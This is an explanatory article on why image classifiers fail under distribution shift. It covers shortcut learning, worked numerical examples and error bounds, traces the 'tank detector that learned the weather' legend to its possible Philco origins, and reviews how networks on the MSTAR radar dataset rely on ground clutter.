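# Why a tank classifier trained on one dataset fails on another: image recognition under distribution shift

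## How an image classifier learns, and what changes between two datasets

In image classification, a computer assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "tank" or "truck". Armed forces use it to identify vehicles in images from cameras, thermal sensors and radar, and call this automatic target recognition (ATR). Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn the pixel values of a picture into a score for each category, using thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Such a network can correctly classify 99% of the test pictures from the same collection as its training pictures, then do far worse on the same kinds of vehicle photographed somewhere else. This usually happens because the network relied on something in the original pictures that is missing from the new ones.

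### Training and testing

Training starts with pictures that people have labeled with the correct category. The network begins with random weights, so its first answers are guesses. For each picture, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct category. It is about 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the average loss over a small batch of pictures, then moves all the weights a short step in the better direction. After many thousands of steps, the average error on the training pictures is low.

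*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2011) defines the goal as minimizing the probability of misclassification over all the pairs of picture and label that the source produces. This goal doesn't require the classifier to recognize turrets or tracks. The classifier can use any pattern of pixels that lowers the average error, even one that misleads it on three pictures in a hundred, because those mistakes raise the average error only slightly.

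A network with enough weights can memorise its training pictures. To detect this, engineers shuffle the collection before training and hold some of it back, perhaps a fifth. The score on the held-out pictures is the in-distribution accuracy. It exposes memorisation well, but because the collection was shuffled, both parts contain the same patterns from how the pictures were collected. Suppose a photographer took every tank picture in woodland and every truck picture on a road. The rule "trees mean tank" then scores perfectly on both parts, and so does a rule based on the vehicle's shape. Increasing the held-out set from a hundred pictures to a million would not help engineers distinguish the two rules. They need pictures from a different source or taken under different conditions, and the score on those is the out-of-distribution accuracy.

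Held-out testing is sound if the pictures the classifier is later used on are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training pictures. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Domain Generalization* that most learning algorithms depend on this assumption, which they call over-simplified.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the images in a model's training set and those it is later used on. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen names for this idea and defined it formally as a change between training and use in P(x, y), the joint distribution of image x and label y. The kinds of shift differ in which part of that distribution changes.

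In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given picture, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the second dataset may show tanks in snow, which should still be labeled as tanks.

In label shift, the class frequencies change but each class keeps its appearance. This often makes a classifier's answers less reliable. For example, a classifier might correctly label 90% of tanks and 90% of other vehicles. If half the vehicles are tanks, 90% of its "tank" labels are correct. If one vehicle in fifty is a tank, it labels 116 of every 1,000 vehicles as tanks, and only 18 of those labels are correct.

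Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, so that P(y | x) differs between datasets. For example, if one team labels self-propelled howitzers, which have tracks, a turret and a long gun, as "tank" and another labels them as "artillery", the correct label for the same photograph depends on the dataset.

Finally, the new pictures may contain classes that the training set never had. A classifier trained to recognize only tanks and trucks has no correct label for a bulldozer. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the addition of new classes semantic shift. The terminology is still unsettled, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts an added class as a form of label shift.

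Two tank datasets can differ in all of these ways at once.

| What differs | Example | Main kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle variant | Extra armour blocks on a hull that was bare in training | Changed inputs |
| Ground | Ploughed field in place of a paved test range | Changed inputs |
| Sensor | Thermal camera in place of a daylight camera | Changed inputs |
| Viewing angle | A drone looking down in place of a soldier looking level | Changed inputs |
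| Distance | A vehicle 30 pixels long in place of 300 | Changed inputs |
| Weather | Snow, fog or low sun | Changed inputs |
| Camouflage | Netting, branches or new paint | Changed inputs |
| Class shares | One tank in fifty vehicles in place of one in two | Changed class frequencies |
| Class list | Bulldozers, absent from training | Classes never seen |
| Labelling rules | Howitzers filed under "tank" or under "artillery" | Changed meaning of labels |

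The right-hand column is a simplification. Distance, for example, changes the inputs, but at some range the image no longer has enough detail to determine the label, so P(y | x) changes too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which the inputs and the labelling change together because they considered it impossible to solve. It is still impossible without further assumptions, since old labels give no information about a new labelling rule.

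Much of the difference between two datasets comes from how people collected them. Dataset bias means regularities that come from the collection rather than from the objects, such as using one test range, one season or one camera crew. Some of these regularities are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, using 22 JPEG compression settings. They assigned one setting to each category and varied how often a picture received its own category's setting. As this link grew stronger, the trained network became more accurate on test pictures that had the same link. Once the link was strong, the network became less accurate on the original test pictures. The pictures would have looked much the same to a person throughout. If an army supplies the tank photographs and the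 truck photographs come from the internet, a classifier could separate the two classes by compression alone.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the model was meant to recognise. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account, which groups decision rules by where they work. Some of the possible rules fit the training pictures. Some of those also work on held-out pictures from the same source, but only some of these keep working when the source changes in ways a person would regard as irrelevant. Rules that rely on shortcuts work on the held-out pictures but fail when the source changes in these ways.

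One demonstration uses images of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images arranged the same way. When the researchers removed the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least one other rule would have fitted the training data, since the stars contained more white pixels than the moons. Nothing in the training images favoured shape over these rules. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

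Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. The first is data in which an irrelevant feature often appears with a class, as when most photographs of cows also show grass. The second is training that rewards any feature sufficient to separate the classes, whether or not it has much to do with the object itself. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. They also doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, since very large collections have systematic biases of their own.

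The definition of a shortcut depends on what someone intended, so it is less precise than it looks. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists competing definitions, including one in which a shortcut is any cue whose link to the label is not causal. For tanks, the choice of definition makes little practical difference, because a tank detector is clearly meant to recognize tanks rather than trees.

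### Woodland and roads: a worked example

An example dataset has 500 pictures of tanks and 500 of trucks. It shows 95% of the tanks and 5% of the trucks in woodland, and the rest on roads. The pictures are somewhat blurred, so shape alone identifies the vehicle correctly only 90% of the time, both in woodland and on roads.

The best way to combine two such cues is to add their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a cue is right. The ground is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, so its weight is ln 19 = 2.94. Shape is right 9 times for every error, so its weight is ln 9 = 2.20. When the cues agree, the weights add up and the answer is nearly certain. When they disagree, the answer always follows the ground because its weight is larger.

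Counting the pictures gives the same result. Shape and ground point to different answers in 140 of the 1,000 pictures. The ground cue is right in 95 of these, where the vehicle is on its usual ground but its shape is misleading, and the shape cue is right in the other 45, where the vehicle is on unusual ground. The best rule that combines both cues therefore follows the ground cue whenever they disagree, so it gives the same answers as a rule that uses the ground alone.

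| Pictures | Best combined rule | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same source | 95% | 90% |
| New source, ground uninformative | 50% | 90% |
| New source, pairing reversed | 5% | 90% |

Nothing went wrong in training. As long as tanks stay in the woods, classifying by the ground is the right policy, and an engineer who compared the two rules on held-out accuracy would choose the one that later fails. The stated confidence would give some warning, but far too little. Under the combined rule, confidence is about 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they disagree. Reversing the pairing raises the share of pictures on which the cues disagree from 14% to 86%, so average confidence falls from 95% to about 72%, while accuracy falls from 95% to 5%.

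In this example, a small change to the training photographs would fix the problem. If the photographer had taken 60 of the 500 tanks on roads and 60 of the trucks in woodland, instead of 25 of each, the ground would indicate the correct vehicle 88% of the time and its weight would drop to 1.99, below that of shape. The best rule would then classify by shape. It would score 90% on held-out photographs, five points lower than before, but would keep that score whatever ground the vehicles were on.

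Real networks do not combine cues this neatly, and they tend to rely too much on the ground. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape partly predicted the label. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied on its colour more than the best rule for combining the two cues would, even where the square's colour was more reliable. The ground fills most of a typical photograph of a tank, so a network could rely mainly on the ground even where the tank's shape is the better cue.

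Learning an unreliable cue first can also slow the learning of the real one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) analyses a simplified network in which one part detects the unreliable cue and another detects the real one. Once the first part has learned its cue, the training signal reaching the second is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of pictures in which the unreliable cue points to the right label. For λ = 95% this factor is 0.19, so the part that detects the vehicle learns at about a fifth of the speed it otherwise would.

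More pictures from the same source may or may not help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the simplicity of a rule and its fit to the data. A network trained on few pictures learns a simple shortcut, but with more pictures it can learn a complicated rule if that rule predicts better. It will therefore learn to use shape only if shape is the better predictor in the training set. With the numbers above it isn't, so after another million pictures with the same pairing the network would still rely on the ground. The paper also describes the opposite danger, that with enough data a network may begin to use intricate cues peculiar to its training sources and become less robust than it was with less data.

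### A limit on the error, and why it rarely gives a usable number

Mathematicians have tried to bound how bad things can get on the new pictures. The best-known result is that of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for the finite number of pictures, it reads:

error on new source ≤ error on training source + ½ × distance between the sources + λ

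This λ, which is different from the one above, is the sum of the errors that the best single rule for both sources makes on each. The proof compares the classifier with that rule. On the new pictures, the classifier can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the new pictures is at most their disagreement on the old ones plus half the distance. On the old pictures, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

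The held-out test estimates the tank classifier's error on the training source. The distance measures how differently the available rules behave on the two sets of pictures. Half of it is the largest change, over all pairs of rules, in how often the two rules disagree on the old pictures compared with the new ones. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, and in practice engineers approximate the distance by training a second classifier to tell old pictures from new. The term λ accounts for the possibility that no rule suits both sources. If a fifth of the pictures in each source show howitzers, and the two teams label them differently, then every rule is wrong about each howitzer in one source or the other. Its error rates on the two sources therefore add up to at least 20%, so λ is at least 20%.

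The bound is easy to calculate for the woodland example if ground and shape are the only two rules available and the new source reverses the pairing. The rules disagree on 14% of the old pictures and 86% of the new, so half the distance is 72%. Shape has the lowest combined error, 10% on each source, so λ is 20%. For the ground rule, the bound is 5 + 72 + 20 = 97%, and the true error on the new source is 95%. For the shape rule, the bound is 10 + 72 + 20 = 102%, and the true error is 10%. The bound adds the same 72% for every rule, including the shape rule, whose error is the same on both sources.

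The bound is even weaker for large networks. If a network is flexible enough to separate the two collections perfectly, perhaps by their compression traces, half the distance can reach 100%, which makes the bound useless. Measuring λ also requires labelled pictures from the new source, which are not available. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023), Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four later bounds of this family on images of digits and on X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favourable. All four bounds on the error were above 100% until Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to tighten them.

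Newer work has improved on this but has not removed the difficulty. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, estimate the error from unlabelled new pictures and get tighter figures, but they assume that one labelling rule holds for both sources, which rules out the howitzer problem. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, derive a bound that can be estimated from labelled samples of both sources. On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the bound was loose but followed the trend of the true error.

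Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on product reviews. They had too little data for their error bound to be numerically meaningful, but their approximate distance between product types correlated well with the accuracy lost in moving from one type to another. They also used the theory to estimate when old data stops being useful. In a setting modelled on those reviews, they found that with more than about 3,130 labelled examples from the new source, it was better to discard the old data, however much of it there was.

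## The story of the tank detector that learned the weather

The woodland example above is invented, but teachers and textbook writers have long told a similar story about tanks as fact. *Detecting Tanks* (Jeff Kaufman, 2015) gives the usual version. The US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each group and tested it on the rest. It classified every test photograph correctly, so the researchers handed it to the Pentagon, which soon returned it because it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

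Nobody has found a record of this experiment. The writer Gwern Branwen searched for one, collected about twenty versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and concluded that the experiment probably never happened. The story may be based on a real tank detector from the early 1960s, but the surviving accounts describe that project as a success.

### How the versions differ

These are seven of the versions in Branwen's collection.

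| Year told | What the network had to separate | What it learned | How the failure came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Weather (tanks in sun) | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| 1998 | Woods with and without tanks | Weather (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon ordered new photographs |
| 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks, in the 1991 Gulf War | Flattering photographs or fuzzy spy photographs | Robot tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
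| 2006 | Real tanks and plywood cut-outs | Clouds or clear sky | A further test showed both in one landscape |
| 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona or grey winter steppe | A live demonstration went wrong |
| 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | How the film was developed | The researchers noticed within hours |
| 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the whole tank |

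The earliest version that anyone has found in print is from 1992, though a BBC television series had broadcast a similar story in November 1991. It appears in "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do", an article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, and Stuart Dreyfus. They used the story to argue that a network will generalise as people do only if it has much in common with the human brain. The article introduces the story as a "legend" and gives no source. Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus printed nearly the same passage in his 1992 book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, but left out the word "legend".

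The 2011 version comes from Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who had followed this research from the start. In his account, the network measured total light, not weather, because a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently and one set of pictures came out slightly darker. He said only that this happened at "one of our research institutions", and he gave no sign of having seen the pictures himself. In the same interview he told a much more specific story about a shortcut he had seen for himself. A friend in Italy had a machine that could distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and found that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell the two apart.

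Branwen considers such contradictions, the missing source and the neat moral typical of an urban legend. Kaufman was also suspicious, partly because so many people would have worked on such a project and none had come forward. However, he had assumed that the work could only have been done a few years before 1992. He withdrew that point in 2017, after a reader sent him a paper from 1964.

### Fredkin's objection and the Philco tank detector

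The computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered an origin for the story in a 2013 email to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI and had retold it. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin objected that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. His account is a decades-old memory of raising this objection, and he did not say that anyone had checked it.

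Branwen suggests that the talk was about a project at the Philco Corporation, which Kanal and Randall described in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964). The place fits, since Nilsson's history of AI (2010) cites a paper on tank detection that Kanal and Randall gave at a Los Angeles convention in August 1964. Other details fit less well, since nothing about Philco's network was random, and it learned from a hundred pictures rather than two.

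Nilsson, who corresponded with two of the engineers, describes how the detector worked. Philco had film of army tank manoeuvres at Fort Drum, New York, taken from a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. The apparatus took a small section of a photograph, enhanced its edges and reduced it to a grid of ones and zeros, 32 by 32 in the later versions. It divided the grid into 24 overlapping blocks of 8 by 8 cells. For each block, the engineers had used 50 pictures with tanks and 50 without to calculate the weighted sum of its 64 cells that best separated the two groups. The apparatus used these sums to classify each block as containing part of a tank or not, and the picture's score was the number of blocks classified as containing one.

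They tested it on another 50 pictures with tanks and 50 without. Every picture with a tank scored at least 11 out of 24 and every picture without one scored at most 7, so a cut-off between those numbers classified all 100 correctly. Nilsson points out that the task was easy because every tank was in a standard position and already isolated in the photograph.

The edge enhancement matters most for Fredkin's objection. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, identifies it as a discrete Laplace filter, which in its simplest form replaces each pixel with four times its own value minus the values of its four neighbours. In an even patch where every pixel is 100, the result is 400 − 400 = 0. For a pixel of 140 at the edge of a bright hull, with three neighbours at 140 and one at 100, the result is 560 − 520 = 40. If sunshine adds 50 to every pixel, the even patch still gives 0 and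 the edge still gives 760 − 720 = 40, because the added light cancels out. Stronger light can also multiply the pixel values. Multiplying them by 1.5 would raise the edge to 60 and leave the patch at 0, but the conversion to ones and zeros would then hide most of the change. A detector that receives only this grid of ones and zeros therefore has almost no way to measure how bright the day was. Branwen quotes a 1962 report in which Philco's engineers noted that the Laplacian removes the absolute brightness scale.

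The classifier could still have used shadows, as in the Dreyfus version, because their sharp edges on a sunny day would survive the filter. Branwen thinks this unlikely too, since the published pictures seem to show similar lighting with and without tanks. But Branwen also concludes that the project could not have had the problem at all, which is too strong, because the test pictures apparently came from the same manoeuvres as the training pictures, and Branwen found no mention of a test on film from anywhere else. The Philco results rule out brightness fairly well, but not some other regularity in the Fort Drum film.

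No correction from Philco ever reached the public. In 1991 Kanal recalled that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and that the promised funding then went to a group working on optical methods. Branwen guesses that Fredkin's question circulated unanswered until people retold it as a finding.

The story could also have come from a different army project, but Branwen argues that such a project would have left some trace, and Liu found little research on recognising tanks. Two accounts do describe such research, though neither mentions a network that learned the weather. According to Nilsson, the Stanford Research Institute tried its MINOS neural networks on tanks in aerial photographs, with money from the Army Signal Corps. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a report declassified in 2005, describes another trainable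 recogniser whose test classes included tanks and empty background. Its engineers complained of an urgent need for a standard collection with several hundred examples of each target.

### Overfitting and dataset bias

Many versions of the story confuse overfitting with dataset bias. Overfitting is the usual name for memorising the training pictures, which shows up when the model is tested on held-out pictures. Dataset bias causes failures only on pictures from a new source.

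In the usual form of the story, the network classifies all 100 held-out photographs correctly. This rules out memorisation, since a network that had only memorised its training pictures would get about half of the new ones right. The failure at the Pentagon is therefore due to dataset bias. Some versions leave out the successful test and have the network fail on the first pictures outside its training set, but still blame the weather. The weather can explain that failure only if the new pictures were taken on a different day, because on the same days it would still have given the right answers. A version from 2003 places the link between tanks and clouds in the test pictures. If the link existed only there, the network could not have learned it.

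Philco's detector was at real risk of overfitting, because a weighted sum of 64 cells can fit almost any labelling of 100 scattered points, including a random one. Any 100 new pictures from Fort Drum were enough to check for overfitting, but not for dataset bias.

### The husky and the wolf

A newer story has begun to change in the same way. In it, a neural network learns to tell wolves from huskies, and its makers discover that it only detects snow. The experiment is real, but Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), built in the fault on purpose. They hand-picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position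 or pose.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether people could spot a bad classifier, one that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including a wolf without snow that it called a husky and a husky on snow that it called a wolf. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then added explanations from their method, LIME, which hides parts of a picture, records how the classifier's answer changes and marks the parts that mattered most. After that, only 3 people trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

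The experiment is evidence, from a small sample, that such explanations help people notice a shortcut. It doesn't show how often classifiers learn one by accident, because the researchers chose the pictures to ensure that this classifier would. Retellings can easily omit that deliberate choice. Branwen found a 2017 essay that presents the snow detector as an ordinary network that had learned the wrong thing, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) cites the experiment in its introduction as a finding about a trained network.

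### Would a modern network learn the weather?

Branwen thought it highly unlikely that a network trained with the usual methods of 2017 would learn to classify by average brightness and be deployed without anyone noticing. Several of Branwen's reasons apply to little besides brightness.

Engineers normalise pixel values before training, which can remove the difference in brightness between sunny and cloudy pictures, depending on the method. Suppose the sunny pictures have an average brightness of 150 and the cloudy ones 100. If the program subtracts each picture's own average, both averages become 0. If it subtracts the average of the whole collection, which is common practice, they become +25 and −25, and the network can separate the pictures as easily as before.

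Engineers also use augmentation, training on altered copies of each picture. Random brightening and darkening makes overall brightness a poor cue if the changes are larger than the difference between the two days. A forest still looks like a forest after the usual shifts, flips and colour changes, so a network could still use it as a cue. Branwen adds that convolutional networks rely more on edges and small patterns than on overall averages, but branches and the border of a snowfield also have edges. Engineers can also display the patterns that a network's first layer responds to. This would expose a pure brightness detector, because its patterns would look like noise, but it would miss a network that recognised trees, because those patterns would look normal.

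Pretraining offers broader protection. Most engineers with a few hundred tank pictures would start from a model already trained on a large and varied collection, then fine-tune it on the tanks. Branwen argues that no simple shortcut works across a thousand categories photographed by many different people, so a pretrained model strongly tends to use real structure. But that structure includes grass, water and sky, and fine-tuning can attach any of them to a label. Branwen's list of real cases includes a competition to identify fish in photographs, where a pretrained network did very well almost at once and then failed on the organisers' validation pictures because it had relied on the boat in the photograph to identify the kind of fish.

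Heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, can expose a background cue of almost any kind. In 2017 the developers of one heatmap tool tested a standard network on a picture of a tank. Covering the tracks affected its answer, while covering the sky had little effect. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, found a real shortcut with a similar map. His students had photographed 54 classes of insect in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but the map showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Heatmaps help only if someone looks at them, and they are less useful for cues spread over the whole picture, such as the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues planted. Another check is to ask the network to mark where the tank is, which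 it could not do if it relied only on the weather or the type of forest.

Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but thinks the story exaggerates it. People routinely use networks in settings far from their training data with considerable success, and if bias often made systems useless, critics could cite plenty of real failures instead of a fifty-year-old fiction. The story may also make people complacent by portraying networks as toys whose mistakes are obvious and funny. Branwen worries more about systems trained to pursue a badly chosen goal, a problem that better data cannot fix. Dataset bias, in Branwen's view, is largely self-limiting because the mistakes a system makes in use supply new training examples.

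That last argument depends on someone finding out that the system was wrong. Users of a photo app can see that it has mislabelled a dog, but an army may never learn what a distant vehicle was. The shortage of documented failures is also weaker evidence in the case of military systems, because their owners seldom publish failures. The Army classified even Philco's success. Branwen's advice to teach from documented cases is still sound, and there is now one for military vehicles. Researchers have measured how well vehicles in the MSTAR radar collection can be identified from the ground alone.

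## MSTAR: radar images in which the ground identifies the vehicle

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Sandia National Laboratories gathered the images from an aircraft in the 1990s, in a programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA. Researchers have used MSTAR as the main test of radar target recognition for more than 25 years, and current networks classify about 99% of its test images correctly. However, a network can often identify the vehicle from the ground in the image. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network that correctly classified nearly three quarters of the test images when the vehicle was missing from them.

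The standard test covers ten types of vehicle: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The training set has 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal, which is called the depression angle. The test set has 3,203 images taken at 15°. Both sets show each vehicle from nearly every side.

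Little else differs between the training and test sets. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022), both contain the same individual vehicles, with the same equipment, at the same positions on the ground. The test therefore can't show whether a network relies on the ground.

### Target, shadow and clutter

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes into an image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. Each pixel's brightness is the strength of the echo from one small patch of the scene, so the image has no colour and shows much less of a vehicle's outline than a photograph does.

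The vehicle, or target, appears as a cluster of bright points, where metal surfaces and corners reflect the pulses straight back. The side facing the radar is usually the brightest. The vehicle's body blocks the pulses from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a dark area called the shadow. The shadow gives information about the vehicle's shape, including its height. On level ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, so a tank 2.2 metres high casts a shadow of 7.2 metres at 17° and 8.2 metres at 15°.

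Everything else in the image is clutter, the grainy echo from the ground and its vegetation. MSTAR's scenes are all flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the height, density and water content of the plants also affect the echo. Clutter takes up most of the image. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) puts the vehicles at roughly 40 by 40 pixels in images of 128 by 128, about a tenth of the area.

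Radar images are much harder to check by eye than the photographs in the tank legend, where anyone could have seen the clouds. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021) that an untrained person can't even tell the vehicles apart in radar images. Such a person would hardly notice that the grass around one type of vehicle is slightly brighter than around another.

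### Warnings from 2004 to 2018

Schumacher and Rosenbach raised the problem in a 2004 paper that compared classification results on MSTAR with results on vehicle images from the British defence company QinetiQ, and Schumacher and Schiller returned to it in 2005. According to Shaya's summary of the two papers, several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting the identical clutter in its training and test images, and the researchers warned against extrapolating from those scores to real conditions. The 2004 paper is a real example of a comparison between tank datasets, decades after the events of the legend. Judging by its title, though, it compared results on each dataset rather than training a classifier on one and testing it on the other.

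These warnings came years before deep networks took over the field, so the shortcut isn't unique to deep networks, though they rely on it too. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing examined a network that scored 97.6% on MSTAR. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten types. In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN* (2018), Zhou, Wang and colleagues examined the correlation between clutter in the training and test images. They trained a network on clutter alone, and Shaya reports that it scored over 40%, compared with 10% for guessing.

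However, the later paper *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) concludes from heatmaps that a network trained on MSTAR used only the vehicle, not the clutter. That may be true of that network, since two networks trained on the same images can depend on different cues. But heatmaps of one network can't establish that the clutter is uninformative, and a network trained only on clutter had already scored four times chance.

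### Blacking out parts of the test images

Belloni and colleagues tested reliance on clutter more directly. They fine-tuned AlexNet, a network already trained on photographs, on whole MSTAR images until it scored 98%. Then, without training it further, they used published outlines to black out the target, the shadow or the clutter in every test image.

| Regions left visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|
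| Target, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target | 34% |
| Clutter | 23% |
| Shadow | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered average accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results differed widely between vehicle types. The network recognised 99% of the anti-aircraft guns from the target alone, but it needed both target and clutter for the T-72. It recognised 94% of the T-72s with only the shadow hidden, 16% from the target alone, and none from the clutter alone.

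At the other extreme, the network recognised the ZIL-131 truck 97% of the time from clutter alone. Belloni and colleagues suggest that "ZIL" may simply have been the network's answer when it was uncertain. A network that labelled every uncertain image a ZIL would score perfectly on the trucks without having learned a shortcut from the ground around them. Without the truck, the average from clutter alone drops from 23% to 14%, and most of what remains comes from the BTR-70, at 70%, and the BRDM-2, at 37%.

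In a milder version of the test, the researchers turned all the vehicles to face the same way, moved a black square of 11 by 11 pixels across the images in steps of five pixels, and recorded how often the network was still right. For the T-72 and several other vehicles, accuracy fell most when the square covered a spot at or near the turret. For the BRDM-2 and the BTR-70, covering part of the vehicle reduced accuracy less than covering part of the background.

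### Dividing the credit

None of these scores says directly how much of a correct answer is due to the clutter, because a region can be useless alone and valuable in combination, like the clutter around the T-72. Li and colleagues addressed this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the three regions, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct type. The value of region i is

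φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all three regions and |N| is their number. The sum runs over every set S of regions other than i, including the empty set, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. The second bracket is what region i adds to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum the average of what region i adds over all the orders in which the regions could appear. The weight is 1/3 when S is empty or contains two regions, and 1/6 when it contains one.

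The accuracies in the table above illustrate the calculation. The classifier always gives a black image the same answer, so v is about 10% for the empty set. Adding clutter raises accuracy by 13 points if the image is otherwise black, 31 if it contains only the target, 11 if it contains only the shadow, and 65 if it contains both. The value of clutter is therefore 13/3 + 31/6 + 11/6 + 65/3 = 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 for the target and 13.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 88, the difference between the 98% accuracy on the full image and the 10% on a black one, so clutter gets 38% of the credit.

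Li and colleagues analysed eight networks. They measured each network's raw score for the correct vehicle type instead of its accuracy, and filled the hidden regions with faint noise instead of black.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clutter's share | Target's share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.08% | 53.23% | 97.17% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.03% | 40.79% | 92.83% |
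| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.29% | 38.16% | 93.06% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.21% | 33.02% | 95.83% |
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.91% | 44.52% | 95.70% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.80% | 36.46% | 98.00% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.39% | 34.53% | 95.81% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.69% | 27.35% | 98.19% |

Of the eight networks, the one with the highest test accuracy owed half its score to the clutter and little more than a quarter to the vehicle. An engineer choosing by test accuracy would have picked it. In seven of the eight, the vehicle and the clutter together were also worth more than the sum of their separate values, by a wider margin than any other pair.

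Part of the cue is brightness. For each image, the researchers calculated the signal-to-clutter ratio, which is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the vehicle's mean pixel value divided by the clutter's. At 12 decibels, the vehicle is about four times as bright as the ground. The ratio varied between vehicle types, but each type had a similar ratio in training and testing, so it helped to identify the vehicle. To remove the cue, the researchers rescaled the clutter in each image to give a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels. For example, raising an image's ratio from 9 to 12 decibels requires multiplying every clutter pixel by 0.71.

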